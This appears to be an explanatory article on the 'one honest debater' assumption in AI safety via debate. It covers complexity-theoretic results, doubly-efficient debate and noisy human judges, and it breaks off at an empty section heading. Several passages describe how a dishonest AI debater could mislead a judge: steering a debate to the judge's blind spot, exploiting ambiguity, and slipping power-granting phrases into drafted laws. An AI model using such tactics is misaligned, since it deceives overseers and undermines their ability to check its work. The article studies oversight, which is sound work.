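# The One-Honest-Debater Assumption in AI Safety via Debate

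## The debate game and the meaning of "one honest debater"

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question. A person, or a weaker program standing in for a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which receives the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on tasks too long or too technical for the overseer to judge directly.

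The scheme assumes that whichever debater argues for the truth can beat any opponent. People often shorten this to "one honest debater is enough." That phrase conflates several different claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
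3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". The arguing is mainly for training. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the rest.

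Neither debater has to defend a falsehood in this game. Both can give the same answer, and a debater can also win by defending the claim that the question is too hard to settle. But the game has to stay adversarial, because each debater's incentive to expose the other protects the judge. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, and saw that this makes things worse. There is no prior definition of honesty to put into the reward, so two debaters with a shared interest could settle on the same consistent lie.

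Whether that protection works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that for players of this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question and do not present it as a theorem. If the claim holds, they hope, among other things, that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training methods can find such a pair, at least approximately.

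*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a blog post summarising a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that debate adds no safety guarantee unless the best debating strategy converges on valid arguments for true conclusions as debaters get better. That is fair as a statement about guarantees, but the assumption can hold for one class of questions and fail for another. Most of the theory since 2018 has gone into finding out for which classes it holds.

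### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Even this short exchange is useful if the judge can rank any two destinations, because if Alice names anything less than the best place, she loses as soon as Bob names a better one.

Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

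The debaters left out nearly everything that bears on the choice, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and Hawaii. All the possible points, counterpoints and counter-counterpoints form a tree far too large to show to a person, and the judge saw only one path through it. The judge can rely on that path because each debater considered the alternatives before choosing a move. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so her losing on the passport is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. A Go beginner uses the same reasoning to judge two professionals by the final score of one game, without understanding any of the moves.

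This only works under rules that would seem harsh among people. A debater who changes position loses. If Alice says Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob wins because Bali beat Alaska. Refuting one of the opponent's points is also enough to win, whereas in competitive debating speakers are penalized for leaving points unanswered.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the losing debater's ability. If Alice resigns because she has never heard of jet lag, her resignation gives the judge very little evidence about jet lag. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who use the same vacation example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), add that answers will get worse if the debaters are bad at predicting which lines of argument would win. If the debaters are mediocre but well matched, Irving and Askell hope only that misleading the judge is still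 a losing strategy. Inferring from the one path debated to the whole tree of possible arguments therefore already assumes something about the debaters' ability.

### Finding answers and checking them

To prove results about debate, researchers model the judge as a limited computer program and ask which questions the debaters can help it answer. Their vocabulary comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

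A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question 100 symbols long, a procedure that takes the cube of the length needs a million steps. One that takes 2 to the power of the length needs a number of steps with 31 digits, which no computer will finish. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", though the definition is broad enough to include procedures that take the hundredth power of the length.

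P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time procedure can answer. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, NP includes the question of whether a university can fit 400 exams into ten time slots so that no student has a clash. Finding such a timetable may require a very long search, but a finished one can be checked by going through the list of students.

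The debate theorems hold whether or not P≠NP, the conjecture that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. Most complexity theorists expect the conjecture to be true, but nobody has published a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called it a conjecture on November 24, 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of its algebraic counterpart, VP≠VNP.

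Irving and colleagues use the two classes to describe kinds of supervision. A judge who answers questions alone can handle P. A judge who checks the work of one powerful AI system can handle NP, because the system finds the witness and the judge only verifies it. The vacation question does not fit this pattern. "Alaska is the best destination" has no obvious short witness, because the claim concerns every other place on Earth. It does have a short refutation whenever it is false, namely one better place. In symbols, the question is whether

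∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads: is there a statement x by Alice such that, for every reply y by Bob, the judge H, looking at the question q and both statements, decides for Alice? A single adviser can supply the x. It takes an opponent to search through the y's. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of rounds can grow with the question, the game reaches a far larger class called PSPACE.

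### Human judgement as an oracle

A real judge is a person, whose judgement nobody can write down as a program. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Anyone may query the oracle, but they see only its answers.

The motivating example is a long legal contract drafted by a language model, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A thorough procedure, such as asking an expert about every passage and every interaction between passages, would settle whether the contract is sound. The procedure is written as an ordinary program, and each question to the expert is a call to the oracle. Running the whole program for every training example would be far too expensive. Debate is supposed to reach the same verdict with only a few calls.

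The debaters can also call the oracle, which reflects the fact that a trained model can often predict what a person would say. Only the judge's calls require human time.

In this setup, the "true" answer is defined as whatever the thorough procedure would return if somebody ran it to the end. As Irving writes in a later post on human error in debate, the complexity models assume that this answer would be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, which it calls a hypothesis, about a process that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each path. If the experts share a blind spot, the "honest" debater in the theorems is the one who defends the resulting error.

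### Completeness and soundness

Once "correct" has a fixed meaning, we can say precisely what a debate protocol must do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a protocol as three programs: a debater A that argues for "yes", a debater B that argues for "no", and a verifier V that judges. The protocol must meet two conditions.

- Completeness: if the correct answer is "yes", then against every possible opponent B′, debater A gets the verifier to say "yes" with probability at least c.
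- Soundness: if the correct answer is "no", then against every possible opponent A′, debater B keeps the probability that the verifier says "yes" down to at most s.

c must be above one half and s below it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and nobody uses randomness, then c is 1, s is 0, and the honest side always wins. Otherwise, the judge can make the error as small as needed by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

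The definition is strong because it fixes the honest programs A and B before the opponent. Even an opponent that studies them and uses unlimited computing time loses to the same honest strategy for each side. A weaker condition would require only that for every opponent, some strategy beats it. Rock-paper-scissors satisfies this condition, since every move loses to another, but no single move beats all the others. A debater with only the weaker guarantee would need to know its opponent before choosing how to argue.

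Not every protocol meets the stronger standard for both debaters. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), an honest Alice has one strategy that wins against any Bob, but the guarantee against a lying Alice is only that, for each strategy she might use, some Bob limits how well she does on average. The proof constructs that Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues describe this as a much weaker condition and give a protocol that restores the stronger guarantee, making honest play each debater's best policy whatever the other does. They also expect it to make training more stable.

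In all of these definitions, "honest" describes how a debater plays. The honest strategy is the behaviour the protocol prescribes for the debater with the correct answer. A system that follows this strategy counts as honest even if it doesn't care about truth, and sincerity doesn't make a system honest if it argues badly.

### Three things the assumption can mean

Someone who says that debate needs one honest debater may have any of these in mind:

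(a) a winning honest strategy exists;

(b) whichever side is true, the debater on that side is able to play the strategy;

(c) training rewards the debaters for playing it, so that they end up doing so.

Completeness and soundness are statements of the first kind. A proof of them gives a strategy and shows that it wins, much as a proof that White can force mate in five gives the moves. The chess proof does not show that the person playing White can find those moves, or that chess lessons would teach them.

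The one experiment in the 2018 paper shows how much the three can differ. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six or four pixels of each image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a false answer in advance and could win with any mistake by the judge, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

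This is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage in that small game, though a liar who could pick the best of nine lies still won about one image in nine. It is no evidence about the other two readings, because the experimenters decided beforehand which player would be honest and told it the right digit. Neither player learned anything, since a search program chose every move by trying out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this design. They reason that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the optimal strategy, and an agent trained all the way to optimal play would become honest. Reading (c) depends entirely on training getting that far.

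Buhl and colleagues separate these steps when they sketch the argument a developer would have to make before relying on debate. They expect a mathematical proof to show that suitably efficient debaters exist at the equilibrium of the game. The claim that training has reached that equilibrium needs separate evidence, much of which they do not yet have. A reward for winning can only reinforce arguments that a debater tries. If the debater on the true side never produces the decisive rebuttal, the dishonest debater gets the reward, even if the theorem is sound.

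Reading (b) is the easiest to overlook, because "one honest debater" sounds like a description of a particular system. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition prescribes honest behaviour for both debaters, for A when the answer is "yes" and for B when it is "no". Which of them has the winning strategy depends on the question, and over a long series of questions each will be on the true side many times. A developer therefore can't secure the assumption just by building one very trustworthy critic to check a less trustworthy proposer.

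Suppose that Bali really is the best choice in the vacation example, and that Alice raises the passport problem in good faith. If Bob has never heard of expedited passport service, he has no answer, and the judge sends the traveller to Alaska even though nobody has lied. Alice's reliability doesn't help, because she is mistaken on this question. The traveller needed a more capable Bob. A strong critic paired with a weak proposer will catch false claims but also defeat true ones that the proposer cannot defend.

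Irving and colleagues' remedy is to let one model play both sides, so that the debaters are equally strong by construction. They say the scheme relies on this, because an Alice who is much stronger than Bob may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Equal strength does put a competent player on the true side of every question, but it is enough only if refuting a lie takes no more ability than telling one, which restates the central claim. The theorem in the 2018 paper avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the debater on the true side can find a winning strategy if one exists.

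## Debaters with unlimited computing power: the PSPACE theorem

When the debaters have unlimited computing power, even a weak judge can settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program H and let the number of turns grow polynomially with the length of the question. They show that perfect play then gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it runs.

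PSPACE includes all of P and NP and, most theorists believe, many other problems. One is deciding who wins from a given position in Go, if the rules cap the number of turns. Another is predicting the state of a physical system after exponentially many steps, as long as the description of the state stays short. A third is counting exactly how many members an exponentially large collection has, when those members are easy to recognise.

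### Each turn adds a quantifier

The more statements the judge hears before ruling, the harder the questions the debate can decide.

| What the judge hears | What the debate decides | Class |
|---|---|---|
| only the question | H(q) = 1 | P |
| one statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| a statement by Alice and a reply by Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| n statements, with n fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP |
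| polynomially many statements | the same formula, growing with the question | PSPACE |

Σ₂P and ΣₙP are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and the subscript counts the alternating quantifiers.

The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose each debater names a bit, 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the bits match. She loses if she goes first, because Bob names the other bit, but wins if he goes first, because she can copy him. The first game corresponds to "∃x ∀y: x = y", which is false, and the second to "∀y ∃x: x = y", which is true. Alice's winning strategy in the second game is a rule for replying, since the bit she needs depends on Bob's. The honest strategy in a long debate is also a rule for replying, and it has to cover every sequence of statements the opponent might make.

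### The proof

The proof takes two lines in the 2018 paper. A textbook result says that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time program H and a polynomial number of turns n such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

H acts as the judge, Alice chooses the statements that go with ∃, and Bob chooses the ones that go with ∀. If the answer is "yes", the formula is true, so at each of her turns Alice can choose a statement that keeps the rest of the formula true whatever Bob says next, and H eventually rules for her. If the answer is "no", the formula is false, so Bob can answer each of Alice's statements with one that keeps it false, and H rules for him.

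The step from the formula to the verdict depends on optimal play. H sees only one path, which is guaranteed to end in the right verdict only if the debater who has a winning strategy plays it. When the correct answer is "yes", Alice must play perfectly, while Bob can play however he likes, and when it is "no", these roles are reversed. If Alice is right but makes a single statement that leaves the rest of the formula false, Bob then has a winning strategy for the wrong answer.

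### Alternation and repeated halving

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described the same link between memory and alternating quantifiers using machines that can branch in two ways. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch if all of them do. They proved that the problems such machines can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor credit the same article with describing PSPACE by two-person games in which both players see every move. In the debate theorem, Alice chooses at the existential branches and Bob at the universal ones.

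The proof that every problem solvable with polynomial memory has such a game uses repeated halving, an idea most later debate protocols borrow. Take a computer with 1,000 bits of memory. Its memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, so if a program on it ever accepts, it does so within that many steps, because after that it would only repeat itself. That number has 302 digits, so nobody could write out such a run. But Alice can write down what she says is the memory's state halfway through, using only 1,000 bits. If the program never accepts, then either the starting state does not lead to her midpoint or her midpoint does not lead to acceptance. Bob picks a half where her claim is false, Alice names a midpoint for that half, and they repeat the process. After 1,000 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. In general, a computation that uses memory S needs about S rounds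 with statements of about length S, or about S² symbols in all.

Chandra and colleagues also proved the converse. A computer can determine who wins a game of polynomial length by searching the tree of possible plays one branch at a time. It needs to store only the current position and the route to it, so the search fits in polynomial memory even if it takes exponential time. An open debate of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge therefore cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE.

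### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving by counting the primes in a range. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26.

Bob makes her split the claim into one number for each half of the range. The two numbers have to add up to 26, or the judge catches her by addition. So at least one of them is false, and Bob, who knows the true counts, picks a half where she is wrong. She then has to split that number too. One way the debate could go:

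| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 up to 50, 11 above |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 up to 75, 5 above |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 up to 88, 3 above |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 94, 2 above |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 97, 1 above |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 98 and 99, 0 for 100 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 98, 1 for 99 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | none: the judge tests 99 |

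The judge finds that 99 is 9 times 11, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming 16 primes up to 50, but then Bob would have challenged that count instead. If she had said 25 at the start and split it truthfully, every number she gave would have been right and Bob would have had no winning challenge.

The judge did seven additions and tested one number. For primes up to 2²⁰⁰, a 61-digit number, the judge would need about 200 additions and one test. Bob's work grows much faster because he has to know which half contains the error, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a range that size. If he guesses instead, he has one chance in two of choosing the half with the error at each split, and so one chance in 128 of reaching the false claim about 99 in the debate up to 100.

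The method depends on the count for a range being the sum of the counts for its halves. Irving and colleagues hope to treat evidence in general the same way, with one debater summarising it and the other challenging any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the pieces of evidence, but that it is unclear whether it works otherwise.

### Private questions

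In the debates described so far, each debater hears everything the other says. Complexity theorists had already studied a version with private messages. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. A verifier questions two provers of unlimited power, one arguing "yes" and the other "no". Kol and Raz explicitly assume honesty only of the prover on the correct side, who does what the protocol prescribes. The opposing prover may behave in any way. Which prover is honest can change from question to question, as in AI debate.

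Debate becomes much more powerful when the judge can question the debaters privately. As Kol and Raz report, Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that a single round of private questions and answers gives PSPACE. Polynomially many rounds give EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's construction for EXP builds on the algebra behind IP=PSPACE, the theorem that a coin-tossing judge can check any PSPACE claim with one untrusted prover and no opponent.

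In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano brought private questions, called cross-examination, into AI debate to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. The prime debate can illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice supports her 26 by saying that there are 16 primes between 1 and 53 and 10 between 53 and 100. Both counts are right if both ranges include 53, but then they count 53 twice. If Bob objects to the overlap, Alice can reply that the second range starts after 53. Her count of 10 is then wrong, because that range has only nine primes, but Bob has already used his challenge. If he had challenged the 10 instead, she would have said that the range included 53.

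Cross-examination lets Bob first ask a separate copy of Alice, which has not seen what came later, whether her second range includes 53. The copy can't tell which answer will help Alice. If it answers "yes", Bob challenges the overlap, and if "no", he challenges the 10. If Alice later contradicts her copy, Bob shows the judge both answers.

Besides clearing up wording, questioning copies of a debater extends what debate can decide in the formal model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in their 2023 paper, report that it extends debate to all of NEXP, the questions where every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. A proof of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines is too long for any transcript, but a line number takes only 1,000 bits. Bob can ask copies of Alice what particular lines contain, showing each copy only one line number. Each answer can depend only on that number, so the copies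 behave as if they were reading from one fixed text.

If Alice's claim is false, that text must contain a bad line. Bob names the line, the copies supply it along with the few lines it depends on, and the judge checks one inference. If the claim is true, honest copies recite a correct proof, and there is no bad line for Bob to name. Copies that answer at random don't help a liar, because Bob can ask several of them the same question and show that they disagree.

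The extra power makes the honest side's job harder, because Bob now has to find one bad line among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and also predict what Alice's copies will say about it.

### How much the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge polynomial time, which could still mean reading an enormous transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how much of the transcript the judge needs to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays its winning strategy.

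Their basic construction deals with circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. Any computation on inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit. Suppose Alice argues that a circuit with s gates outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written a 1 at the output gate, he can name that gate instead. Otherwise he accepts.
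3. The judge reads the gate number Bob gave, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

Bob's gate number takes log₂(s) bits and the values take three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. If the true output is 1 and Alice wants to end on a 0, she has to miscalculate at least one gate, and Bob needs to identify only one. The paper calls this cross-examination too, although Bob doesn't question any copies.

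To cover PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge. The debaters first hold the ordinary debate with H as judge. H runs in polynomial time, so it has a circuit of polynomial size. Alice writes out every gate of H's computation on the finished debate, Bob names a faulty gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the question is 1,000 bits long and H needs 1,000³ gates, the new judge reads 33 bits. In the prime debate, Alice would also write out the addition of her counts and the test of 99, so the new judge would not have to do either calculation.

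A judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The converse nearly holds. The problems a judge can decide by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the question. The bound is also close to the best possible. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, has at most about 2^ℓ places it could look. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, 2^ℓ must be at least about n. Randomness barely helps, since a judge allowed to err a third of the time still needs log(n) − 3 bits.

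The number of bits the judge needs can be even lower if they are counted differently. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to listen to more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates put their statements into a suitable error-correcting code, a voter who tosses coins to decide where to listen needs only a constant number of bits for any question in PSPACE, however long the debate. This is consistent with the log(n) − 3 minimum because Condon and colleagues assume that the voter already knows the question and count only the bits read from the debate.

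Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their result as strong theoretical support for debate as a method of oversight. It is good evidence that the judge's reading time need not be the main limit on debate, but it does not make the honest debater's job easier. Although Bob can easily find the faulty gate by running the circuit himself, the debate that comes before this step is hard, and there the proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and judges who have to make value judgements among the open problems.

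### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a judge who never errs at the last step. Its judge, H, is a program whose verdict counts as correct by definition. A human judge, however, might know every prime up to 100 but also believe that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice can then claim that there are 26 primes and steer the debate to 91, because she decides at each split which half gets the extra prime. Bob follows her there, and the judge rules for Alice. This judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers but less than 99% reliable in a debate, because the liar chooses where it ends. Bob could still win if the rules let him go one step further and show the multiplication, provided the judge gets that right.

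The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. They built a website for a game that shows how little genuine evidence may be enough. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. They can say anything, but each can reveal one real pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth. Bob would lose this advantage if Alice could forge a pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, though they played the game only informally.

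The facts must also be deterministic. A debate about a long simulation works like the halving argument above, with Alice stating midpoints until the two sides disagree about a single step. Suppose the system tosses a coin at each step, and Alice reports a thousand heads in a row. Each step is possible, so Bob has no false step to point to, although the whole run has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. He could point to the share of heads in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic exists in general. Fixing all the random choices in advance, as part of the question, makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem applies again. But Irving and colleagues think realistic debaters would probably be unable to learn the resulting protocol, especially for chaotic systems.

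The largest assumption is that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the original framework needs an honest strategy that can simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In the debate about primes up to 2²⁰⁰, a laptop could do the judge's share of the work in well under a second, but Bob's 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

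## Debaters with limited computing power: doubly-efficient debate

In practice, a debater is a trained model with limited computing time for each question. A theorem about unlimited debaters may therefore describe a game that no real model can win honestly, for example because the honest side would have to search through every possible solution. Such a theorem also doesn't show which side benefits when both have limited time. If a lie takes a minute to invent and a century to refute, giving both debaters an hour favours the liar. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the subject, though it grants that the PSPACE theorem makes it tempting to think people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

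Brown-Cohen and colleagues took on both problems in their 2023 paper. Their model, doubly-efficient debate, keeps the completeness and soundness conditions given earlier and adds a budget for each participant:

- The debater with the correct answer must be able to win in polynomial time.
- The opponent may use any amount of computing time.
- The judge's time may grow at most in proportion to the length of the question and the length of one query to the human oracle. Ideally, the number of queries stays constant however long the computation is.

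"Doubly" means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. The liar has unlimited computing power, so the honest debater must be able to refute even a very laborious lie with modest effort. This requirement makes the 2018 claim about lying and refuting precise enough to prove for some classes of problems.

### Naming one wrong step

Suppose a program M answers the question in T steps, some of which are queries to the human oracle. Alice claims that M outputs 1, and Bob disputes this. They proceed much as in the debate about circuits, with steps in place of gates. Alice writes out the whole transcript of M, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge redoes that step, consulting a person when the step is an oracle query. Alice wins if her entry for that step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

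If M outputs 1, Alice writes the true transcript, which passes any check. If M outputs 0, her transcript must contain an error, and Bob finds the first one by running M once, however long Alice spent composing the transcript.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this research, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York State laws. A few key phrases in those laws gave him enormous power without the legislators who voted for them realising it. A language model that drafts laws might insert similar phrases. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent, an "anti-Moses", would scrutinise the draft, so a person would have to examine only the phrase in dispute.

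Theorem 5.3 in the paper applies to any problem that a program solves in T steps with oracle queries of length l. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) oracle queries, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The honest side always wins. The logarithms come from keeping track of positions in a long transcript.

For a program of a million steps with queries 1,000 bits long, the honest debater does about 20 million units of work and the judge about 20,000, leaving out constant factors, and a person answers one question. If the program has a billion steps instead, the honest debater's work rises to about 30 billion units and the judge's to only about 30,000, while the person still answers one question.

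The judge's share is so small because cross-examination, as this paper uses the term, also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. This protocol needs only the selective reading, and nobody questions any copies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result for a judge who must read the whole transcript (Theorem 5.1). In that protocol, the debaters use the repeated halving from the PSPACE proof, and the judge needs O(S log T) time, where S is the size of the program's memory. If the million-step program uses 100,000 bits of memory, the judge's work rises from 20,000 units to two million. The number of human judgements is constant in both protocols.

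The important difference from the PSPACE theorem is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the honest debater's work against T, the time needed to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. Honest play then takes little more computation than solving the problem, which is feasible if T is a million. In the debate about primes up to 2²⁰⁰, T is about 2¹⁰⁰, which is too much computation for the theorem to help. Li and colleagues accordingly describe doubly-efficient debate as solving "a more limited class of problems" than the original proposal.

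### When people give different answers

The basic protocol assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noise in human judgement among the main gaps in the 2018 model, and most of their paper's technical work addresses it.

The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's written plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. This plan is the program M. Deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw requires judgement, so that step is an oracle query, and experts will disagree about some studies.

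Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the oracle stochastic to represent disagreement between people. For each query, the oracle picks a person at random and returns that person's answer, so repeating a query may give a different answer. M now counts as solving the problem if it outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is "yes" and below 1/3 when it is "no".

Alice can no longer write down the one true transcript, because there isn't one. She and Bob build a transcript together, one entry at a time:

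1. Alice reports a probability p̂ that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either accepts the step or aborts the debate.

If Bob aborts, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say "yes" with p̂. Alice loses if the gap is too large and wins otherwise. If Bob never aborts, the last entry is the verdict, and the judge doesn't have to ask anyone.

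Steps 2 and 3 stop either side from choosing the entries. If Alice picked the random number alone, she could report an honest probability of 3/4 and then always pick a number that gave the entry she wanted. With two numbers, only one debater has to choose at random. Even if Alice's copy always picks 0, hoping for a 1, Bob's number is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the entry is 1 with probability 3/4. The copies have to be separate because a debater who saw the other's number first could pick its own to force the result.

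In the caffeine debate, Alice might exclude a study and report that 3/4 of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob thinks her estimate is too high, he aborts, and the judge sends the question to human raters. If about 3/4 of them see the flaw, Alice wins the whole debate on that one point, so a careless objection could lose Bob the debate.

### The Lipschitz condition

The judge can estimate a probability only to within some tolerance, so Alice can misreport every probability slightly without getting caught. Over a long computation, these small errors can add up to a wrong verdict. The theorem therefore covers only programs that small errors cannot sway very much. A program M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

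|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · maxᵤ |P[O(u) = 1] − P[O′(u) = 1]|.

Here u ranges over the possible queries. If no query's chance of a "yes" changes by more than ε, then M's chance of outputting 1 changes by less than Kε. K is at most proportional to T, and a small K means that M's output is not very sensitive to these changes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of a population's answers with their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of people say "yes". They argue that a statistic as sensitive to small changes as the XOR is hardly worth asking for. Suppose that 1,000 people would all say "no", and then each acquires an independent 0.1% chance of saying "yes". The average moves by 0.1 percentage points, while the probability that the XOR is 1 rises from 0 to 43%.

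That seems right about surveys, but the paper's motivating example is fragile in much the same way. A long contract is sound only if every passage is sound. If a program asks one person about each of 1,000 passages, and each person has a 0.1% chance of wrongly objecting, the program rejects a perfect contract 63% of the time. Its K is about 1,000, as large as the number of queries. Asking several people about each passage and taking the majority would greatly reduce K, if people mostly agree about each passage. So whoever writes the program has to build in this robustness before the debate starts.

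Theorem 6.2 covers K-Lipschitz programs. The table compares its costs with those of Theorem 5.3.

| | One fixed answer per query (5.3) | Answers vary between people (6.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Judge's queries to people | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Verifier says "yes" to a true claim | always | with probability at least 3/5 |
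| Verifier says "yes" to a false claim | never | with probability at most 2/5 |

The figures 3/5 and 2/5 are weak mostly because the program itself may be wrong up to a third of the time, so a liar who follows every rule can win that often by luck. The protocol adds little error. In the proof, the honest side wins on a true claim with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634. The 1/150 covers the accumulated misreporting. One factor of 49/50 allows for bad luck in Alice's own estimates, and the other for bad luck in the judge's sample.

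In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) explains that the 3/5 chance of success only needs to be above one half. A majority vote over about 130 debates then raises the chance of the right verdict from 60% to 99%.

### The size of the constant

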